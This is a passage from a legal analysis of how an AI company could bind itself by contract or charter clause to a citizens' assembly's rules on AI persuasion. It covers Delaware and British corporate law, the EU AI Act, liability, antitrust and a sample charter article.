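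A promise to follow an assembly is therefore most open to challenge in its first three years or so, since the court thought the Moelis suit was late after roughly that long. The company itself may also bring the challenge. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the trustees of a charitable foundation had agreed who would succeed each of them. When the surviving trustees changed their minds, they asked the court to declare that the agreement had never bound them, and the court did. An AI company's board could likewise respond to an unwelcome decision by arguing that its predecessors had no power to make the promise. The 2026 ruling gives the promise's defenders a better answer, because a company that has benefited from a voidable agreement for years may have lost the right to challenge it.

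### Whether an assembly needs a share

Section 122(18) removes much of this uncertainty, but only for contracts with "current or prospective stockholders" or people who own stock through somebody else, and only when they contract in that capacity. An assembly that owns no stock cannot use the section to make its own contract with the company.

The same limit does not apply to the body whose approval the company must seek. Under such a contract, the company may agree not to take specified actions without the consent of "one or more persons or bodies". These "may include" directors and stockholders, which implies that they may also include others. A founder or a charitable foundation that holds shares could therefore sign an agreement barring the company from changing its persuasion rules without an assembly's consent. The assembly would not need to own shares, but the stockholder who signed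 would ordinarily be the one entitled to enforce the agreement, and might lose interest or sell their shares.

Giving the assembly a share would reduce that dependence. An assembly usually lasts a few weekends and has no legal existence, so the owner would have to be a lasting vehicle, such as a non-profit or a trust. Section 122(18) sets no minimum holding, so one share appears to be enough. It would be safest to put the company's promises in the share purchase agreement, because the vehicle would then clearly be contracting as a stockholder. The company must receive something in return for its promises, but the board decides the minimum and may count the stockholder's agreement to do something. Even an option to buy a share may be enough, since Laster's *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?* treats the recipient of a stock option as a prospective stockholder.

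No court has ruled on whether an assembly can come within the section by holding a token share solely for that purpose. A hostile stockholder would argue that the arrangement is a sham. The better reading is that a token share is enough, because the legislature did not require a meaningful stake, though it could have.

The company may also promise to take "actions specified in the contract", but a clause that obliges it to do whatever an assembly decides could cause difficulty because it specifies very little. It would be safer to describe the action in detail, for example by promising that within 60 days of receiving a text on AI persuasion that falls within the remit, the company will publish it as its rule and withdraw any feature that breaks it. A consent right is safer still, because the contract can list exactly what the company may not do without consent. But a consent right only stops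 the company from changing an existing rule, and adopting a new one still requires the company to act.

The legislature's official summary of the law lists further limits. A contract under section 122(18) can be enforced against the company but not against its directors, so it cannot fine a director who votes against its terms. Any board or stockholder approval that the statute requires is still needed, and a court will not order the company to proceed without a required stockholder vote. A company's charter can forbid it to make these contracts. When a company gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, section 141(a) applies in full. The vehicle should therefore hold rights against the company and avoid becoming part of its management.

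A company that gives the assembly no share can still rely on its general power to make contracts. The Delaware General Assembly confirms that such contracts may contain the same kinds of terms. But unlike section 122(18), that general power does not expressly override section 141(a), so a court might return to Laster's seven features. The company can avoid most of that argument by giving the assembly one share.

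### When a decision is costly or dangerous

Section 122(18) does not change directors' fiduciary duties. Those duties apply when directors decide to sign an agreement and whenever they decide whether to perform or breach it.

The business judgment rule gives directors some protection in both decisions. A court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors who bind an AI company to an assembly should therefore study the likely costs, take advice and record why the company gains, for example because customers and governments will trust it more. They should not rush, since the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) for approving the sale of their company after a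 two-hour meeting with almost no preparation. Directors who used an assembly to protect their own jobs would also lose much of the rule's protection.

Suppose the company has signed the agreement, and an assembly forbids a persuasive sales feature that earns $200 million a year. If the agreement is valid, the directors can reasonably conclude that keeping the company's word is worth more than the feature, and a court would be unlikely to interfere. But they must actually reach that conclusion, because the business judgment rule protects decisions, and a board that adopts an assembly's text without discussing it may not have made one. Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and large companies commonly include such a clause. Directors who follow an assembly honestly therefore face a more realistic danger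 from a court order that stops the company from complying than from damages.

The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from people whose expertise they reasonably trust. The reports must concern matters within those people's "professional or expert competence", and the people must have been selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". A hundred people drawn by lot do not fit that description very well. The scientists who advised them might, unless an independent organiser chose them to keep the company out of the selection. The board should therefore commission its own report on what each decision would cost and whether it is safe, even if the agreement leaves it no power to reject the decision on those grounds.

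A dangerous decision also involves the directors' duty of oversight, which Delaware courts developed from the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and treat as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

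Directors can't hand their duty of oversight to an assembly. Suppose the assembly votes for a permissive rule on persuasion, and the company's safety team later finds that the model is talking vulnerable users out of taking their medicine. Directors who ignored the finding because the public had voted for the rule would be in a weak legal position. Plaintiffs rarely win oversight cases, especially over business risks that involve no breach of the law, but no sensible board would sign an agreement that required it to do nothing in such a case. The agreement could let the company suspend a rule at once on evidence of serious harm, but require it to recall the assembly within a fixed number of weeks. If the company failed to do so, the rule would come back into force. The directors could then respond to the emergency without gaining the power to settle the matter alone.

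### Whether a fiduciary out would empty the promise

Lawyers often address these risks with a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets directors depart from an agreement when their duties demand it. The court in *Omnicare* required one in a merger agreement. Section 122(18) does not require one, but a nervous board will probably ask for it.

A broad clause that released directors whenever they thought compliance was against the company's interests would defeat the commitment. Directors always have a duty to pursue those interests, so they could apply the clause to any decision they disliked. Yarra Valley Water could have used it to keep the rebate that its jury wanted to abolish.

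A recent settlement shows how much the drafting matters. Goosehead Insurance had given its founders approval rights similar to those in Moelis. In 2022 it made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its shares fell by more than 21% in a day. A stockholder sued. Under the settlement, the board may act without the founders' approval if it reasonably determines that this is "necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties", but it must normally give them notice and a hearing first. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) called the standard tight because the founders could challenge in court whether the board's view was reasonable and whether the action was actually necessary.

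An agreement with an assembly could borrow this wording and go further. It could require the company to give written reasons, prove necessity before an independent judge or arbitrator, and keep the assembly's rule in force during the dispute, except in an emergency. It could also state that lost profit alone is never enough. But the drafters should not make the directors' freedom depend on an outside lawyer's opinion. In two cases in Laster's survey, *Bally's* and *ACE*, boards had agreed to such a condition, and judges doubted that directors could let a lawyer decide what their duties required.

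Leaving the clause out would not necessarily make the promise stronger. According to the legislature's summary, a court may still refuse to enforce an agreement if making or performing it breaches a fiduciary duty. Delaware judges have also said that directors have no "Houdini-like powers" to escape valid contracts, so the extent of this exception is uncertain. A narrow written exception makes it clearer to both sides when the promise binds and gives a court less reason to invent a wider one.

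### The duties of the outside body

Under section 141(a), if the charter gives some of the board's powers to other people, they exercise the board's "powers and duties" to the extent the charter states. A charter that simply gave an assembly the board's authority over model behaviour might therefore make its members fiduciaries of the company. A nurse invited to say what the public should accept from AI might then be legally required to put the company's interests first, and its stockholders could sue her. The Delaware statute on reimbursing legal costs covers directors, officers, employees and agents, so members who are none of these would need a separate written promise that the company will pay their costs.

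A right to give or refuse consent carries much less risk, because people who hold contractual rights may generally use them for their own purposes, unless they use them to take control. In *Basho Technologies* (2018), the Court of Chancery held that an investor had become a fiduciary by blocking a company's other sources of funding until the company had to accept the investor's terms. Since 2025 the statute has defined a controlling stockholder more narrowly, as someone who has a majority of the votes, can choose a majority of the board, or combines at least a third of the votes with managerial power equivalent to majority control. A vehicle with one share and a veto over persuasion rules would fall far short of all three tests.

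A non-profit's members and managers would still have duties, but these would come from its own founding documents. It could require its managers to carry out the assembly's decisions faithfully and to spend nothing on other causes. Those duties would fit much better than a duty to the company's stockholders.

### The simpler British rule

British law reaches a similar result more directly. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, with two exceptions. A director may act under an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts its directors' future discretion, or in a way authorised by the company's constitution, which for most companies means its articles of association.

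The exception for agreements is wider than section 122(18), because the other party does not have to be a shareholder. It follows *Fulham Football Club v. Cabra Estates*, a Court of Appeal decision from the early 1990s. The club's directors had promised to support their landlord's plans to develop the ground, and the club received a large sum in return. They later wanted to oppose the plans and argued that their duty to the club came first. The court held them to the promise because they had judged the deal to be good for the club when they made it. The directors of a British AI company could likewise contract with an assembly's non-profit if they judged the deal to be good for the company.

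Directors' other duties, including the duty to promote the company's success, would still apply when they signed the agreement. The exception also requires a real agreement or a provision in the company's constitution. If a company only announced in a blog post that it would follow an assembly, a director who then stopped thinking about the matter could be in breach.

British law is stricter about people who instruct directors. Under section 251, a "shadow director" is someone whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. Shadow directors owe the same general duties as ordinary directors, so far as those duties can apply to them, and can be personally liable if the company keeps trading when it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency. The section exempts professional advisers and people performing functions under legislation, but it has no exemption for citizens'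 assemblies.

A single assembly that decides one question probably falls outside section 251, because directors cannot become accustomed to instructions they receive once. A permanent body that issues rulings every few months is at greater risk of being a shadow director, even if it covers only one part of the business. The Court of Appeal held in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v. Deverell* (2000) that a shadow director's influence need not extend to everything a company does. Choosing new members by lottery for each assembly would protect the members, but not the non-profit that passes on every decision. The non-profit's best defence would be that the directors are performing a contract, as they do when a bank enforces the terms of a loan. The contract should confine the non-profit to delivering the assembly's decisions.

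## Legal obligations the company keeps whoever decides

A company can validly hand a decision to an assembly and still be responsible for the results. Regulators, injured users and investors never signed the agreement that delegates the decision, so it can't take away their rights. If an assembly approves a rule on AI persuasion that turns out to be unlawful, the authorities will fine the company that ran the model, not the assembly's members.

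Most of the relevant laws set minimum standards, so an assembly can usually demand more caution than the law does without causing a conflict. Conflicts arise mainly when an assembly allows less caution than the law requires, or when it forbids something that one of a few laws obliges the company to do.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The duties fall on the model's "provider", defined as a body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing). An assembly does not place anything on the market, so the company remains the provider even if the public wrote every rule the model follows.

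All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find (Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among those risks. The AI Act also bans some manipulative systems and requires chatbots to tell people that they are not human.

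The duties on model providers took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

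An EU amending law, summarised by Cooley, took effect on 27 July and delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on model providers stayed on schedule. The same law also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Commission says these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

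An assembly's decisions could conflict with the Act by being too permissive or too strict. The assembly might let sales chatbots pass as human, which the transparency rules forbid. Or, to prevent manipulation, it might forbid anyone to make the model manipulate people, even in a test, which would stop the company from doing the testing that Article 55 requires. Timing is also a problem, because the Commission will not wait for the next assembly before ordering a change.

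The agreement should state that an assembly's decisions add to the company's legal duties and never reduce them. The company could obey a regulator's order at once, provided it told the assembly. If a decision conflicted only with EU law, it would still apply outside the EU. The same clause would cover American laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The clause should not cover voluntary codes. Most large providers will probably use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they may use other adequate means. A company that rejects an assembly's rule for conflicting with the Code should have to show that no other means would satisfy both the assembly and the Commission.

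### Claims by injured users

Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue the company for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) or under product liability law, which makes companies responsible for defective products. American courts are still working out how these rules apply to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided who was responsible.

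A closer case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a sixteen-year-old filed in California in August 2025. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI relaxed the Model Spec's rules on conversations about suicide in the year before their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused ChatGPT. The parents use a written rule of model behaviour as evidence of a design choice, and another plaintiff could use an assembly's rule in the same way.

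The company would presumably reply that the public chose the rule, but this is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company argued that it had no need to carry radios because hardly any tugs did. The court held it liable anyway, since even a universal practice can be careless. An assembly's approval is evidence that reasonable people accepted a risk, but a court decides for itself whether taking the risk was reasonable. An assembly also cannot consent to a risk on behalf of a stranger's child.

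The assembly's decision might carry slightly more weight in a product liability case. In California, one test for a defective design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A representative group seems well placed to answer that, although after several weekends of listening to experts, its members know more than ordinary consumers do. The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The assembly's records could help the company by showing that it considered safer designs carefully, or help the plaintiff by showing that an expert warned the company about the exact injury that later occurred.

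European law leaves even less room for the defence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but an assembly's rule is a contractual requirement at most. The directive also bars companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

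The emergency power discussed earlier, which lets a company suspend a rule when there is evidence of serious harm, is the most useful protection here. The company should also insure itself against claims arising from an assembly's rules, and its promise to pay the members' legal costs should extend to the non-profit that represents them.

### What participants may see

An assembly needs good evidence, but several laws limit what a company can show it. The limits are stricter for a listed company. Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and went public the next month.

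Under Regulation FD, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a listed company may not give important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless it also tells the public. Some members of any large American assembly will own shares. The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so every member should sign such an agreement before receiving any of it.

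The agreement should also ban trading explicitly. In the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, a judge held in 2009 that a promise of confidentiality did not by itself include a promise not to trade. An appeals court revived the case the next year without deciding that question.

The vote itself may be valuable information. If an assembly decides to forbid a very profitable feature, a hundred people will know it before investors do. The simplest precaution is to hold the final vote on a weekend and publish the result before the market opens on Monday.

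Trade secrets need similar care, because the law protects them only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Officials who receive a company's secrets under the AI Act are bound by statute to keep them confidential (see the end of *Article 55*), but assembly members have no such duty until they sign a confidentiality agreement. That agreement must still let them report wrongdoing to the authorities, and the SEC penalises companies whose confidentiality terms discourage people from contacting it.

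Privacy law affects the most useful evidence, which is how the model talks to real users. A conversation about politics may reveal a person's political opinions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specially protects. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation. For now, the company should use invented conversations, or real ones from people who have agreed to share them.

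American export controls treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens within the United States. Permanent residents are exempt, but people on temporary visas are not. Excluding foreigners would make the assembly less representative, so it is better to exclude the controlled material. For example, people deciding how far a chatbot may go in changing someone's mind need to see what it says and how often it succeeds, but they don't need the model's source code.

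The company could also cite any of these laws to justify hiding awkward evidence. To guard against this, an independent specialist could sign a strict confidentiality agreement, read the original material and tell the members whether the company's summary is fair. If the company refused to show the specialist something relevant, the specialist could tell the members, who could assume it was unfavourable.

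### Government orders and contracts

A government can override a company's promise with a legally binding order. It can also make keeping the promise expensive by refusing to buy from the company. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both measures.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

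On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

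Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. In August the district court struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to the company's refusal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

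Suppose an assembly had imposed those two restrictions under a binding agreement. Anthropic would have been legally free to obey the assembly, since no law required it to sell to the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. The designation made refusal expensive (Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business) but not illegal. A feasibility exception for illegality should therefore not have released the company from the agreement. An order under the Defense Production Act would have conflicted with the agreement, but Hegseth did not carry out that threat, and it is uncertain whether the Act allows such an order.

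The clause should cover binding orders and exclude threats, contract terms and lost sales. It should require the company to challenge an order its lawyers think is probably invalid, and to restore the assembly's rule when the order ends. A company that fears losing a very large customer can negotiate a cost limit before the assembly meets.

Public support would probably not have protected Anthropic. The appeals court's majority worried that an overly restricted model might fail during a military operation, and that worry applies whoever chose the restrictions. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the Pentagon. He would probably have objected just as much to a veto held by a hundred people chosen by lottery.

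The district court also found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its usage terms by technical means. If an assembly forbids a military use, the ban may therefore amount to only a sentence in a contract. The assembly's remit should specify whether the company must merely include that sentence or must refuse to supply customers whose compliance it can't check.

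### Joint promises by several companies

Antitrust law makes it dangerous for all the leading AI companies to agree to bind themselves to one assembly, even if doing so would keep them from losing customers to a less scrupulous rival. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

AI companies may be sued over little more than publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind those products on 18 September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies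 had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement to give customers less for their money, and they want to represent paying users across the country.

The suit is less than three months old, and there appears to be no ruling yet on whether the statements amounted to an agreement. The companies can plausibly answer that saying an industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. Amodei's essay had also acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate or at least enable the discussions. But a binding joint assembly would create a written agreement between competitors, which the subscribers' case may now lack.

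Good intentions would not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement can also be illegal when it doesn't concern prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

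The legal risk of a joint promise depends on its subject. American courts often tolerate shared technical and safety standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A common rule that chatbots must not lie to voters would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but one on when companies may release new models would be much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. Meta's 2025 advisory forum with five other companies avoided most of this risk because each company could decide for itself what to do with the results.

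A company acting alone is legally much safer, and even the subscribers do not object in their complaint to a company that decides by itself to slow down. The company's contract with an assembly's non-profit is still an agreement, but the non-profit is not a competitor, and the contract restricts only the company's own products. The company should not make its promise conditional on similar promises from rivals. If the same non-profit works for several companies, it must not pass their plans between them, and each company should decide separately whether to join.

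The disadvantage is commercial. In a July 2026 statement that the lawsuit now cites as evidence, senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies that want a common rule can lobby for one together, because American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

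### A worked feasibility exception

Under all these clauses, someone must decide whether a conflict is real. The company has an interest in finding one, the assembly has an interest in finding none, and a court could take years. An independent reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, is a better choice. The company and the non-profit should appoint the reviewer together before the first assembly meets, for a fixed term and with the fee paid in advance.

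The following timetable fits within the 60 days suggested earlier for carrying out a decision on AI persuasion.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the decision, and the non-profit publishes it |
| 10 | Last day for the company to publish a notice of conflict |
| 20 | The non-profit replies and may suggest wording that avoids the conflict |
| 30 | The reviewer publishes a ruling with reasons |
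| 45 | A small group, which the assembly elected before it dispersed, accepts or rejects any new wording |
| 60 | The company has carried out everything that the reviewer did not excuse |

The notice must quote the words that cause the problem, name the law or order they conflict with, list the countries affected and propose the smallest change that would solve it. The company shouldn't have to publish its lawyers' advice, since that could make it available to anyone who later sues. But the company must give its own reasons, and the reviewer can commission a separate legal opinion.

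For a legal objection, the company must prove to the reviewer that carrying out the decision would probably break the law. Proving only that it might break the law would be too easy, because a good lawyer can find some legal risk in almost anything. For a technical objection, the company must show what it tried and why a competent outside engineer with the same resources would also fail.

Suppose the assembly adopts four rules and the company objects to three of them.

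| The assembly's rule | The company's objection | The reviewer's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The model may not argue for a political party unless the user asks | None | The rule takes effect in full |
| Nobody may make the model manipulate people, even in tests | Article 55 requires adversarial testing | Upheld in part: the ban covers products, but the company may test on simulated users and informed volunteers |
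| A sales chatbot may use a human name and need not mention that it is an AI | EU law requires it to tell people | Upheld in the EU and wherever else the law requires disclosure; the rule applies elsewhere |
| No government may use the model to influence its own citizens secretly | A defence ministry will cancel a large contract | Rejected: losing a customer is not a legal conflict |

The rest of the decision takes effect on time even if one sentence is unlawful. If the elected group rejects the reviewer's wording, that wording still applies until the next assembly can reconsider it. The company's old rule does not come back in the meantime, because that would let the company gain from every dispute.

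A company that misses the ten-day deadline must still obey the law, and its directors' duty of loyalty forbids them to knowingly break the law. But the company should owe whatever the agreement charges for a breach, or it will have little reason to raise problems promptly. If a new law or order arrives later, the company complies immediately and publishes its notice within ten days. If the order is secret, the company tells the reviewer as much as the law allows instead of publishing a notice.

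The reviewer's ruling does not bind regulators or courts. If the AI Office later finds a rule unlawful, the company follows the AI Office, and the reviewer decides only what the company then owes the assembly. Each exception lasts only as long as the conflict with the law. The company must check every year whether the law has changed, and if the change removes the conflict, the assembly's original wording takes effect within 60 days.

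## Writing the commitment into the charter of a public benefit corporation

The charter is the safest place in Delaware law for a promise that limits directors, as the Moelis case suggested. A charter clause binds future boards, and anyone can read it.

### What a charter may contain

Section 102 of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows a charter to include "any provision for the management of the business" and any provision limiting the directors' powers, unless it is contrary to Delaware law. Delaware courts have read this broadly. In *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004), the Court of Chancery upheld a clause that removed the directors' statutory power to choose a record date, which determines which stockholders may vote. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld clauses that required certain lawsuits by investors to be filed in federal court. Neither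 case involved outsiders deciding how a company's products behave, but section 141(a) expressly lets a charter give board powers to other people.

A company could use that permission to give an assembly the board's authority over a subject such as AI persuasion, but its members might then owe the company the same duties as directors. If the charter exempts directors from damages for carelessness, the exemption also covers assembly members when they exercise board powers under the charter, though they could still be liable for disloyalty to the company.

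The charter could also give a "public director" enough votes to outvote the other directors on questions about persuasion. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others on any subject. The public director would still have to use independent judgment and could not safely promise to vote as an assembly decided.

It is better for the charter to leave the board's powers unchanged and limit what the company may do until an assembly has decided. The assembly's decision is then an event that changes what the charter permits, and the assembly does not manage the company.

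### Whether an assembly's decision counts as a fact

Section 102(d) allows most charter terms to depend on "facts ascertainable" outside the charter, provided that the charter explains "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the terms. The section excludes a few terms, including the company's name, its lifespan and its directors' protection from damages, but not clauses about management. It defines "facts" to include "a determination or action by any person or body", which very likely covers an assembly's vote.

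The difficulty comes from *Seavitt*, the 2024 case in which Laster refused to let a charter adopt the terms of a private agreement. He reasoned that a charter can take a fact from outside as a "specific input", but the rules that use the input must appear in the charter itself. In an earlier case, the dating company Bumble had a charter that gave ten votes to each share held by a "principal stockholder", and a separate contract determined who those stockholders were. That was acceptable because the charter took only names from the contract. In *Bicoastal* (1991), a charter barred the company from buying back certain shares if doing so would breach any of the company's contracts. This limit depended only on whether a breach would occur, and the charter did not adopt the contracts' terms.

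Laster wanted to protect the stockholders' vote on amendments and to let anyone reading the charter find its terms there. The 2024 statute on stockholder agreements made this workaround unnecessary for most companies, but JD Supra's *Chancery Decision Provides Instructive Guidance on Referencing Private Agreements in Corporate Charters* describes his reading of section 102(d) as still instructive.

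Suppose a charter required the company to obey whatever rules an assembly wrote. If the assembly then wrote twenty pages on persuasion, a hostile stockholder would argue that these were new charter provisions that nobody had voted on. The company could answer that its charter had not changed, since it had always included the duty to follow the assembly, and that the statute expressly mentions determinations. That answer is reasonable, but a company can avoid most of the argument by drafting the clause differently.

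The charter could forbid the company from selling AI products that change people's political opinions, except through practices an assembly has approved. The main rule would then be in the charter, and it would depend on only one outside fact, whether an assembly had approved the practice. This arrangement would be close to the one in *Bicoastal*.

This design also solves two problems from earlier sections. The company would have a commercial reason to call an assembly, because it could not get an approval without one. And because an approval permits a practice without requiring it, the directors could withdraw a dangerous product at any time without breaking their promise. The drawback is that an assembly could not order the company to build anything, though it could attach conditions to an approval. For example, it could approve political debate with a chatbot only if the chatbot also gives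 the opposing case.

### Adopting, amending and repealing the clause

A new company can put the clause in its first charter. An existing one must amend its charter under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. Delaware courts require the board to approve the amendment before the stockholders vote on it. The amendment then needs a majority of all the votes that stockholders could cast, including those they don't cast.

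The main weakness of a charter clause is that it can be repealed by the same procedure used to adopt it. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the company's registration statement. Under the default rule of a stockholder majority, they could approve a repeal without any other stockholder's vote, but the board would have to propose it first, and a trust elects most of the board.

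A charter can require a larger vote, and under section 242 only the same larger vote can remove that requirement. The table shows how much support founders with 50.1% of the vote would need from other stockholders.

| Votes needed to repeal the clause | Further votes the founders need | Share of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 16.6% | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9% | 50% |
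| 80% | 29.9% | 60% |

Section 242 does not require the larger vote when the company first adopts such a clause. Founders with a bare majority and a willing board could therefore bind themselves to an 80% rule that they could not later remove alone.

Because the percentage is of all outstanding votes, stockholders who don't vote in effect support keeping the clause. This would protect the public, much as Facebook's turnout threshold protected the company. But many small investors never vote, so an 80% rule might also make mistakes in the clause almost impossible to correct. The drafters should therefore leave as much as they can for later assemblies to change without an amendment.

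A class vote could also protect the commitment. If an amendment would harm the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of one class of shares, the holders of that class must approve it separately. Repealing an ordinary clause about assemblies would not trigger this vote. In the *Fox* and *Snap* cases (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the phrase covers only rights that belong particularly to that class, and a duty to consult the public belongs to no class. To get this protection, the company would have to attach a right, such as a veto over repeal, to a special share and give that share to a trustworthy holder.

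A special share can prevent repeal of the clause without an assembly's consent, and the statute plainly allows it. It would be unwise to rely instead on a charter provision that simply requires that consent, though this might seem simpler. Section 242 provides for larger votes by directors and by holders of voting securities, but has no equivalent for outsiders, and Laster quotes an earlier decision that a charter may not alter the section's procedure. A company could argue that the provision adds a step and leaves the statutory ones intact, and section 102(d) gives that argument some support.

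### A sample clause

The following clause covers a single subject and leaves the details of recruitment and evidence to a published procedure.

> **Article Nine. Political persuasion**
>
> 1. From 1 January 2028, the Corporation shall not offer to the public any AI product that it designed to change users' political opinions, or that it knows to have that effect, except through a practice that an Assembly has approved.
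>
> 2. An Assembly is a group of at least 100 adults whom the Convener chooses by lottery to resemble the population of [named countries]. The Convener is [named non-profit]. The Corporation shall pay for at least one Assembly each calendar year.
>
> 3. An Assembly approves a practice when more than half of its members vote for a written description of it and the Convener publishes the description and the result. The approval lasts until a later Assembly withdraws it. A withdrawal takes effect 60 days after the Convener publishes it.
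>
> 4. This Article does not require the Corporation to break the law. A Reviewer, whom the Corporation and the Convener appoint jointly, shall decide whether a conflict exists.
>
> 5. The Convener's publication of a result is a fact ascertainable outside this certificate. The Assembly, the Convener and the Reviewer do not exercise the powers of the board.
>
> 6. This Article is separate from the balancing requirement in section 365(a). Any stockholder may sue to enforce it.
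>
> 7. The Corporation may amend or repeal this Article, or adopt anything inconsistent with it, only with 80% of the voting power of its outstanding stock.

Paragraph 7 is the most legally secure because it applies the statute directly. Its wording must be precise, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Centaur Partners* (1990) that clauses requiring a larger vote must be "clear and unambiguous". It would also need further wording to stop the company from avoiding it by merging or by moving its incorporation to another state.

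The first three paragraphs probably fall within the general power to regulate management, but no court appears to have ruled on a charter that makes a product depend on a vote of people chosen by lottery. The written description in paragraph 3 is the part most open to legal challenge. A one-page description of a practice looks like the subject of a yes-or-no decision, but if assemblies began approving long codes of conduct as "descriptions", a court might well treat them as outside provisions, whatever the wording of paragraph 5. Despite the second sentence of that paragraph, a court could also decide that a body with a veto over a major product was exercising the board's powers.

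Paragraph 4 is a short form of the feasibility exception worked out earlier.

Paragraph 6 depends on the principle that a charter is a contract between a company and its stockholders, so anyone who owns a single share can ordinarily ask a court to enforce it. The company might argue that any harm from a breach falls on the company. If a court agreed, the stockholder would have to bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, and would usually need to show that the board could not be trusted to decide whether to sue. It is uncertain whether a charter can prevent this outcome simply by declaring that any stockholder may sue.

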